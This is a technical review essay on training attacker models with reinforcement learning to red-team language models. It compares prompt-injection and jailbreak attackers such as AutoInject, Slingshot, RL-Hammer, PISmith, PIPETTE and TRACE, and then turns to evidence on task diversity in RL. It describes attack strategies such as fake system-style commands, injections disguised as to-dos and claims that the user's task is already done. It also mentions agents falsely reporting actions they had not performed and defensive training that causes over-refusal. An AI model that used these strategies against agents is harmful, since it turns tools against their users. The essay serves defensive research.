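Prompt injections are a harder test, because the target has to take a particular action. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) use reinforcement learning to train AutoInject, a small attacker model that generates suffixes for injections. They test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. AutoInject normally trains from scratch on each pair of a user's task and an attack goal, so it works as a search.

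Chen and colleagues tested transfer by reusing AutoInject's suffixes unchanged on other tasks. AutoInject had learned each suffix on one of five banking pairs. For comparison, they also trained RL-Hammer, another group's attacker policy, on 114 banking tasks. Both attackers trained against GPT-5-nano. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Target | AutoInject, one goal across 16 banking tasks | AutoInject, eight pairs from all four domains | RL-Hammer, the same eight pairs |
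|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

On four of the five targets, suffixes from single pairs did better across domains than a policy trained on 114 tasks. RL-Hammer's 25% success rate on GPT-5-nano also looks narrow, because it succeeded only on the two banking pairs among the eight. Training on more than a hundred tasks from one domain evidently did not produce an exploit that worked in other domains.

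However, this comparison doesn't show that five goals are better than 114, because the two methods do different tasks. AutoInject adds its suffix to a fixed, human-written text that already states the goal and is worded as if it came from the user, while RL-Hammer has to write a new attack for each pair. On the full benchmark, a human-written template of this kind succeeded without any learned suffix in 20% to 24% of pairs on three of these targets, so part of AutoInject's transfer may be due to the text around the suffix.

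The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also odd. The suffixes came from banking tasks, yet they succeeded far more often across four domains than within banking. The success rate must depend heavily on which goals and tasks are in the test, and eight pairs are too few to average out that variation.

### Slingshot

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker policy called Slingshot. Its target is an agent with tools such as an email or bank account. Slingshot has no tools and must persuade the agent to use its own in a prohibited way. A program checks whether the agent took the required action, which gives the attacker little opportunity to earn the main reward by fooling a judge. A language model also gives partial credit for coherent attempts.

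Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot on 70 tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. They then tested it on 41 harder held-out tasks, where the untrained attacker succeeded in at most 6% of attempts. With 100 attempts at each task, Slingshot averaged a 67.0% success rate, compared with 1.7% for an untrained attacker whose prompt included strategic advice.

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts averaged 80.4%. If Slingshot had a 67% chance of success on every task, at least one of ten attempts would almost always succeed. The exploit must therefore work very reliably on most tasks and almost never on roughly a fifth of them, which evidently require a different approach.

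The held-out tasks were harder than the training tasks, but may not have been very different. Nellessen and Kachman wrote a set of scenarios by hand and expanded them to 575 tasks by rewording them and swapping details, such as one kind of identity number for another. They selected the training and test tasks from this pool by difficulty. The 70 training tasks may therefore contain far fewer than 70 distinct goals. If so, the result is stronger evidence that a few goals are enough for training, but weaker evidence that the policy generalizes to new kinds of goal.

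Slingshot converged on short commands that resemble instructions from a computer system, although the researchers had expected it to develop elaborate persuasion. Separate training runs produced variants of the same style. When Nellessen and Kachman limited the attacker to one message but let that message be much longer, it still wrote about 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its best success rate in training with one message was 73.1%, close to the 77.4% it reached with up to three.

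Slingshot's success across a range of goals did not always carry over to new target models. After training against a Qwen model, it succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 but no more than 1% of the time on Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. Its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 56.0%, but an untrained attacker with a plain prompt achieved 40.7% on the same model.

### Why one style can serve many goals

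An attacker with one style can succeed at many different goals because it can use one template for all of them, as Li and colleagues' attacker did.

In the simple model above, such an attacker keeps $s$ fixed and changes only $g$. Its success across goals depends on how much that one strategy weakens refusal. A second strategy adds nothing on goals where the first already works. Repetitive attacks are therefore poor evidence that an exploit is narrow, though they are better evidence that the attacker may have missed others, which is the main concern of researchers who favour varied strategies.

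### Where the argument weakens

The argument is weaker if a developer defends some topics separately, for instance by adding a classifier that blocks answers on one subject. The classifier is separate from the model, so an attack that suppresses the model's refusals may have no effect on it. If none of the attacker's training goals trigger the classifier, the attacker also isn't trained to evade it.

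It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether a target has separate defenses. Wang and Qi's search found a working suffix for all ten misinformation questions, usually within six steps, but for only seven of ten suicide questions, even with 200 steps. The target might have a separate defense for suicide, or the topic might just trigger the shared mechanism more strongly. A better test would compare several strategies. If the target has one mechanism of the kind described above, the same goals should be hardest for every strategy. If one strategy worked for fraud but not for violence, and another did the reverse, that would mean the target has more than one mechanism.

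Goals that require different actions are a more serious difficulty. Chen and colleagues point out that a more compliant target won't necessarily use the right tool with the right details. On the small model Qwen3-4B, Zou and colleagues' search, which aims for agreement, succeeded in 23.0% of injection attempts. AutoInject, which aims for the action itself, succeeded in 42.5%. The most widely successful reusable suffix worked on only 70 of 949 pairs (about 7%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while suffixes that AutoInject learned separately for each pair worked on 58%.

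Slingshot's failures suggest the same problem. About 33% of its attempts failed, but the judge found a refusal in only 10% of attempts, so at least 23% failed for some other reason. Jailbreaks can have this problem too. When Wang and Qi asked for a program, their suffixes tended to produce a list of steps instead of code. Kabir and Tiganj's models produced false reports of completing actions that they had no means of performing. Defeating refusal may take only a few goals, but an attacker that must also elicit the right action probably needs training on different actions.

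An attacker that relies on one shared exploit can also lose most of its ability at once. When Wei and colleagues removed the movement towards answering, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Even an attacker that knew about the defense and optimized an image against it succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests.

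Wei and colleagues' defense acts on the mechanism itself, so it stops several kinds of attack. Training a target on known attacks may produce a narrower repair. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on 32 difficult pairs. None of the six human-written templates they tried succeeded on more than one pair, while AutoInject succeeded on about 22%. An attacker that had learned only those templates would have made the model look almost invulnerable. Training that attacker on more goals would not have helped if the same templates had earned the reward on all of them.

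## The case that varied strategies and targets matter more than varied goals

If an attacker can meet hundreds of goals with one template, adding more goals that the template can meet does not train it to find a second strategy. Researchers who make this argument want developers to reward new strategies directly, or to train the attacker against targets that each resist different attacks.

RL-Hammer, the attacker policy that did poorly outside banking in Chen and colleagues' comparison, was trained on varied goals, but its attackers often converged on universal strategies. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained it on 310 prompt-injection cases with goals as different as sharing a password and moving files. The version trained against GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of 100 held-out cases. In one run, the attacker left the goal exactly as written and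 put a few polite sentences around it. Wen and colleagues point out that one could then discard the attacker model and keep the template. Another run settled on a commanding tone, so at least two strategies were available, but training gave the attacker no incentive to find both in a single run.

If a red-team policy keeps repeating one exploit, a developer who only wants a high success rate may not mind. The repetition matters more if the developer wants to repair the target, since thousands of copies of one exploit may train the target to resist only that exploit.

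### More successes, but no better repair

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also produces better training data for the target. It compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, a newer prompt-injection attacker.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, designed it for targets that block almost every attempt. Ordinary GRPO does badly there because the attacker overfits to the wording of its few successes. Its entropy falls, its attempts become nearly identical, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works widely. PISmith adds a bonus for entropy whenever entropy drops below a set level. The strength of the bonus depends on the mean reward $\bar r$ at the current step:

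$$\beta(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \quad \text{if } \bar r < \tau,$$

and it stays at the small value $\beta_{\text{base}}$ once $\bar r$ reaches the threshold $\tau$. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of rare successes, for example by up to five. The pressure to explore is therefore strongest when nothing works and fades once something does. That is sensible for finding a first strategy, but it removes most of the pressure just when the attacker could start looking for a second.

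He, Wang and colleagues trained both attackers for 250 steps on the same 560 pairs of a user's task and an injected task. Many pairs probably share an injected task, so there are likely far fewer than 560 distinct goals. They saved every attack that worked at any point and trained the target on the collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the target learns to take the actions it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

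They then attacked the retrained targets with three methods not used in training. One was a fixed set of attacks that imitate chat formatting, and the other two were automated searches that could make about 250 attempts per pair. The 40 test pairs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark not used in training. The last two columns show the highest success rate any of the three methods reached.

| Target | Attacker | Training pairs compromised at least once | Attacks collected | Highest rate after reinforcement learning | Highest rate after supervised fine-tuning |
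|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith compromised more training pairs on both targets, but its attacks left the target more vulnerable in three of the four settings. In the fourth, supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, they left it slightly less vulnerable.

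With 40 test pairs, each pair moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Three of the four differences are only one or two pairs and could easily be chance. The large difference, for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, is eight pairs, which is still slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples. The study is reasonable evidence that twice as many compromised pairs brought no clear benefit, and weaker evidence that PISmith's attacks were worse. He, Wang and colleagues also chose the 40 pairs from those on which fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample.

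### Why rewards for varied wording fail

He, Wang and colleagues suspect that PISmith compromised more pairs by applying the same few strategies more widely. Its entropy bonus doesn't prevent this, because the bonus acts on individual token choices, and an attacker can vary its wording while repeating one strategy.

Wen and colleagues had already tried rewarding diversity directly, using four rewards for attacks that differed from one another, some based on wording and others on meaning. Measured diversity rose, but often because the attackers changed capitalization or put irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

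We should expect this from a reward for difference. Only some parts of an attack make it work. If the attacker changes those parts, it risks losing the reward for success, but it can change the rest without that risk. Giving diversity more weight mostly increases the reward for changing the parts that don't matter. Beutel and colleagues ran into the same problem when their attackers added arbitrary text.

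Such measures of diversity may also rise when a developer adds goals to the training set, even if the attacker has learned nothing new. He, Wang and colleagues point out that names, email addresses and account numbers dominate a comparison of whole attacks, so two attacks with the same strategy and different goals can look very different.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE is instead designed to reward the strategy behind the text. A language model reads each successful attack, lists the strategies in it, and explains each one without mentioning the attack's particular goal. One strategy is to pretend the user's task is already finished, so that the agent moves on to a new one.

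The program turns each explanation into an embedding. Thousands of explanations describe the same few strategies in slightly different words, so the program compresses them into a dictionary. If the columns of $X$ are the embeddings, it looks for a dictionary $D$ and weights $\Gamma$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\,\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1}.$$

The first term is small when combinations of the dictionary's columns reproduce the explanations well. The second is small when most of the weights are zero, so each explanation uses only a few columns. He, Wang and colleagues used 32 columns, each standing for one basic strategy, and had a language model name and describe each one.

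When the attacker succeeds again, the program finds the dictionary entries closest to the new attack's strategies. A second language model then grades from 1 to 5 how completely those entries account for the attack. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this grade is the explainability score, ES. The attacker's coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi(\tau')\,\big(1 - \text{ES}(D_\ell, d)\big),$$

where $d$ is the attack, $D_\ell$ is the current dictionary, and $\Phi(\tau')$ is 1 if the target carried out the injected task in the resulting run $\tau'$ and 0 if it did not. A success that the dictionary fully accounts for earns no coverage reward, and one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however unusual it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. The ordinary reward for success remains, with twice the weight.

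The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It adds strategies from successes that scored below 0.5 and keeps the older ones. The attacker therefore gets a high reward for a new strategy only for a short time, and can't get it again by returning to an old strategy.

He, Wang and colleagues also used the score to check whether the attackers kept finding new strategies during training. At nine points in training, they built a dictionary from everything an attacker had found so far and scored how well it accounted for the unseen chat-formatting attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two measurements.

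A collection that only grows can't lose a strategy, so PISmith's decline must come from the measure. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the dictionary and push out rare ones. They have not checked the grader against human judgments. PIPETTE's attacker also trained on the same score, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

The success rates after retraining are better evidence because they do not depend on the grader. The highest success rate against Qwen3-4B was 20.0% after reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning on them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. All four are lower than the rates for RL-Hammer and PISmith.

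The coverage reward may not explain all of PIPETTE's advantage. PIPETTE also compromised the most training pairs (70.54% and 41.07%) and collected the most attacks, so its advantage could come partly from quantity. It also used PISmith's entropy bonus and sampled differently, with twelve pairs per step and six attempts at each. The other two attackers sampled four pairs per step, and RL-Hammer made 32 attempts at each while PISmith made 16. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE sampled each pair about five times on average, and the others less than twice. He, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their defensive training separately, but not the parts of the attacker's reward.

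### Making old attacks stop working

Earlier researchers tried to get varied attacks from a fixed target, for example with the curiosity reward that Beutel and colleagues used for comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found such rewards hard to balance, because the attacker tended either to repeat itself or to write varied prompts that did not work.

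They trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead. This method does not look for the highest reward. It learns to write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p(x) \propto R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x, y)\big]\Big)\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first factor is large when a classifier gives the target's reply $y$ a high probability of being toxic. The second is large when an ordinary language model gives the prompt a high probability, a sign that it reads naturally. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each factor. An ordinary attacker with two equally good prompts can always use the same one without losing reward, but a GFlowNet meets its objective only if it uses both equally often. Because the results depended heavily on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, Lee and colleagues collected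 the successful prompts and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all.

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Lee and colleagues also describe, keeps a pool of attacks and has language models modify them repeatedly, without training an attacker. This can build a broad collection of attacks.

In all these methods, the target doesn't change, so an attack that works at the start of training still works at the end. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the target during the search. The attacker first trains as usual. The target then learns to refuse the attacks found so far, the attacker returns to its original state, and the search starts again. Attacks the target now refuses no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. At the end, Yun and colleagues train a final attacker on the attacks from every round.

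Active Attacks compares its method, which also retrains the target, with GFlowNet training alone, using the same number of queries. The published examples from the GFlowNet attacker are close paraphrases of one request, for a private person's address, while those from Active Attacks also include violence and hatred. When a target had trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, 31.28% of the attacks from Active Attacks still worked on it. Only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks worked on a target that had trained on attacks from Active Attacks. Retraining the target added about 6% to the training time. The variety of the attacks levelled off after five rounds.

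The attacks also helped protect other models. Yun and colleagues collected them from a 1.5-billion-parameter target and used them to train Llama-3.3-70B, which then resisted 99.28% of attacks from the methods under comparison. When trained on the GFlowNet's attacks instead, it resisted 70.51%.

Part of this improvement may be over-refusal. Some of the published attacks are questions a model could answer harmlessly, such as whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, and the target learned to refuse them. Yun and colleagues found no loss of ability on six standard tests, but those tests cover subjects such as science and arithmetic and would not detect new refusals of harmless questions about sensitive topics.

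### Why several targets might help

Training against different targets can diversify an attacker's strategies, much as training on different goals diversifies the content of its attacks, because an attacker with one strategy can beat only the targets on which that strategy works. If three targets appear equally often and a different strategy works on each, an attacker with a single strategy succeeds at most a third of the time. The benefit depends on the targets having different weaknesses, since three targets with the same weakness would be no better than one.

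Wallace and colleagues say they train GPT-Red against many targets because, in preliminary runs with one target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the target was training too. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at attacking that particular target but did worse on others, and was more likely to collapse.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the attacker had learned to examine each target and write an attack to suit it.

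That is a plausible reading, but failure to transfer does not prove it. An attacker that wrote many fragile variants of one strategy could also find different variants that happened to work on different targets. Wallace and colleagues do not report success rates for the runs that collapsed, and they do not compare the attacker trained on nine targets with one trained on a single target.

This kind of training produces tailored attacks only if the attacker can also tell which target it is facing. GPT-Red can do this because it tries drafts on the target before it submits an attack, but RL-Hammer can't. Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on an easy target and a hard one together, mainly to give it some early successes, and it earned the full reward only when the same attack beat both, which favours a single attack that works on every target. Training on several targets can therefore lead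 to either specialized strategies or a universal one, depending on what the attacker can observe about its target.

### How badly attacks transfer between targets

It is easiest to see how much the target matters when the goals stay the same. Wen and colleagues trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker for each of several commercial models, using the same 310 cases and a small Llama model as the easy second target each time. The table shows success rates on the held-out cases.

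| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 24% | 77% |

Every attacker did well on new cases against the target it had trained on, but most did badly against other targets. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini had learned an exploit that worked for many goals but on very few targets. Some of the variation may be luck, because separate runs can settle on different strategies.

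Multi-turn jailbreaks show the same dependence on the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, an attacker that holds a conversation of up to five turns. Its training estimates how much each turn contributed to a success by removing that turn and having the target answer the final message again. Each attacker trained on the same 520 harmful requests. The table gives the average success rate of single attempts on three sets of test requests.

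| Trained against | Success on training targets | Success on other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.94% | 42.05% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.08% | 71.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.43% | 69.10% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | 85.85% | 89.60% |

The attacker with the highest success rate on its own target lost more than half of that rate on the other two. Qwen2.5-7B was the easiest target, and He, Wen and colleagues suspect that an attacker trained against a weak model learns too little about getting past stronger ones. They found that an attack could often recover after Qwen refused one of the first two messages, but that an early refusal from gpt-oss-20b usually meant failure. An attacker trained on Qwen therefore has less reason to learn to start carefully. Training against a hard target evidently produces more skills that transfer.

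The last row is weaker evidence for training on two targets than it looks, because its only unseen target is Qwen, which is easy to attack, while the averages in the middle rows each include a harder model. The attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b alone averaged 71.95% overall but succeeded against Llama only 56.0% of the time on one set of requests, which implies a considerably higher rate on Qwen, perhaps not far below 89.60%. He, Wen and colleagues also removed a penalty for provoking refusals when they trained on two targets, which they say was to improve transfer.

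The two-target attacker also transferred to commercial models. Given five attempts per request, it succeeded on 96.7% of requests against GPT-4o and 93.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. So 520 requests were enough to train an attacker that transferred widely when it trained against two well-chosen targets, but not when it trained against one easy target.

### Strategies may still depend on goals

Supporters of varied goals can answer that which strategies work depends on the goal. Disguising an injection as an item on an agent's to-do list might persuade the agent to send a file, but it seems a poor way to make the agent answer like a pirate. An attacker trained only to cause actions might never discover how to change a target's style. Beutel and colleagues attribute some of the variety in their injection attacks to the variety of goals. But their main measure of diversity compares whole attacks,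 so some of that variety may reflect differences in the goals rather than in strategy.

The PIPETTE experiments don't settle this, because He, Wang and colleagues used the same 560 pairs throughout. Their results suggest that a long list of tasks is not enough to produce varied strategies, but they do not show that the coverage reward would have found as many strategies with ten goals as with the full list. If some strategies work only for certain goals, a short list would limit what any reward for new strategies could find. PIPETTE also visited each pair more often than the other attackers did, so it may even have benefited more from the variety of tasks.

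Active Attacks is also ambiguous evidence. Its attacker receives no goal, and Yun and colleagues judge variety by the category of harm, such as privacy or hate. For other attackers, these categories would count as different goals, not different strategies. Retraining the target made the attacker move to other categories, but a developer could have obtained that kind of variety by adding more categories to a list of goals.

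The studies also measure different things. He, Wang and colleagues measured how much the target learned from the attacks, not how well the attacker handled unfamiliar goals. One universal template could do very well on unfamiliar goals and still be poor training material. A developer who wants a high success rate on new goals might therefore need a different attacker than a developer who wants to repair a target.

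Some of the data needed to test whether strategies depend on goals may already exist. PIPETTE stores the injected task for every successful attack and extracts a list of the strategies each one used. A researcher could count the distinct strategies that appear for one injected task, for ten and for all of them. If a single task already produces most of the strategies, adding goals does little to make them more varied. If the count keeps growing with each new task, a developer who wants varied strategies will need varied goals.

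## Whether learning from more tasks brings generalization: evidence from reinforcement learning

Red-team researchers have rarely varied only the number of attack goals, so the best evidence on how the number of training tasks affects generalization comes from other learning problems. Researchers have run that experiment with video-game levels, regression problems, logic puzzles and mathematics questions.

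These experiments vary different things. A developer can add tasks of one kind, such as more levels of the same game, or add new kinds of task, such as new games. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes expanding the set of tasks under fixed rules from building new worlds with different rules, and criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for both. For an attacker, leaking a second file is the same kind of goal as leaking the first, while getting the target to answer like a pirate is a different kind.

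### More tasks of one kind

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple game called CoinRun, in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. They trained each agent on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, for the same total amount of play, and tested it on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the results for the larger of their two main networks, averaged over five repeats.

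| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. Training on more levels shrank this gap from 33 percentage points to less than one, but the number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of those and 68.1% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

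Generalization also improved without more training levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, making the agent's actions more random during training improved its results on new levels more than several standard methods of preventing overfitting did.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 games, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved results on the training levels. The researchers think the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum. If attackers behave similarly, adding goals won't necessarily reduce success on the goals a developer already has.

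In another Procgen experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order and had to pass each one to reach the next. Most became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An attacker that always meets the same few goals in the same environment could likewise look capable while having learned little that carries over to other goals.

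### A threshold between recalling and solving

More training on the same tasks can help or harm generalization, depending on how many tasks there are. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$, and the training set contained $M$ different values of $w$. The model saw up to 16 examples of an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and had to predict each output from the examples before it.

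A model could do well in training by working out which of the $M$ known tasks it was facing. The best predictor of this type estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{recall}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

A training task gets a high weight $p_i$ if it fits the examples well, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates $w$ from the examples and works equally well on new tasks:

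$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The effect of further training, however, changed sharply at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks moved the model towards recall, while above it they moved the model towards ridge regression, even though recall would have scored better in training.

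The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When that model was trained on too few tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so stopping training early would have helped. Similarly, Padmakumar and colleagues found that success on some held-out goals peaked before success on the training goals.

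These models learned by prediction, not reinforcement learning, and all their tasks were of one kind. Raventós and colleagues also warn that it is unclear how to divide language into tasks and count them. We therefore can't infer anything about attack goals from the particular numbers. The interaction between tasks and training may carry over, so an attacker may become narrower if a developer gives it more attempts at the same small set of goals.

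### More kinds of task

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the missing red-team one. They used nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 problem types, with a program for each type that generates unlimited problems and checks the answers. The first set contained only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a number game, and the larger sets added puzzles and problems about graphs. They trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on each set and tested them on 50 held-out types.

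Every model did better on the held-out types as more types were added to the training set. Because multiplication alone supplies unlimited problems, Zeng and colleagues conclude that more data of one kind is not enough. However, the largest set also included types similar to some in the test. It had sorting with one stack and a variant of the skyscraper puzzle, while the test had sorting with two stacks and the ordinary skyscraper puzzle. Part of the improvement may therefore come from larger sets being more likely to include something similar to the test types. Zeng and colleagues also used only one selection of types for each size, so an unhelpful choice for the small sets could exaggerate the effect.

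A further run started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on about 136,000 varied problems and trained it on all 400 problem types. Its average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points when training continued on the old problems with three times the computing power. The run also adjusted the difficulty of each type as the model improved, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

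Other studies found smaller benefits. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Training on ten types of problem raised its average score on outside benchmarks from 50.4 to 53.6. Training on three types, with over three times as much data for each type, raised it to 53.0. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than quantity, but training on three types produced about four fifths of the gain.

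*EnvFactory* (2026) describes training models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments. Models of all three sizes did better on a separate test of tool use with each increase in the number of environments. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which the paper presents as diminishing returns. But the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment helped equally.

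Which tasks a developer adds can also matter more than how many. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) compares three training sets for a model that works inside a harness. Six families of short tasks gave an average of 27.1 on the test benchmarks, a broad mixture that included those six gave 31.6, and synthetic tasks designed to teach particular useful behaviours gave 31.0. A developer who knows what an attacker should learn might therefore get most of the benefit of variety from a few well-chosen goals. The broad mixture is more useful when the developer doesn't know what the attacker should learn.

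*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four kinds led to better results on mathematics than training on 25,000 real contest problems, though neither set included mathematics. The four kinds included predicting a program's output and working out its input. Here too, the sets differ in more than the number of kinds, since only one is synthetic.

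### One training example

The strongest evidence for small training sets comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, repeatedly on a single question. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 questions that included that one. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

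One of the successful questions was how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do most of the steps, and the stored answer was slightly wrong. Training on just one question raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points for nearly every question the researchers tried. The main exceptions were a question with a wrong stored answer and one so hard that the model almost never received a reward.

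The model soon answered the training question correctly almost every time, but it kept improving on other questions for more than a thousand steps. Much of the later improvement depended on a bonus for varied output. By the end, its reasoning on the training question had turned into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test questions remained normal.

Wang and colleagues also found that better formatting explained much of the gain. When they rewarded the model just for giving an answer in a readable format, whether right or wrong, its MATH500 score reached 65.0%, about three quarters of the improvement. The untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and training stopped this. Showing the model the sail question and a worked answer in the prompt, without training, raised the score to 59.0%.

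Red-team studies could have the same problem. Padmakumar and colleagues give the lowest reward when their program cannot extract an attack from the output, so some of their attacker's improvement may come from learning the format. An attacker rewarded only for well-formed attacks would be a useful comparison.

The result is also weaker on other models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one question raised the six-benchmark average by 1.5 points and 1,209 questions raised it by 2.3. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a few questions helped noticeably more than one, with gains of 6.9 points from one question, 9.4 from four and 10.5 from sixteen.

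### What critics made of the result

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups one-example training with other weak signals, such as random rewards and incorrect answers, that help Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than Llama or OLMo models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If random rewards can produce a gain this large, a large gain from training on one question is poor evidence that the model learned much from that question.

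One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent improvements on a new benchmark that the model could not have memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found large gains from incorrect rewards in the newer Qwen3-8B too, though with weaker signs of memorization.

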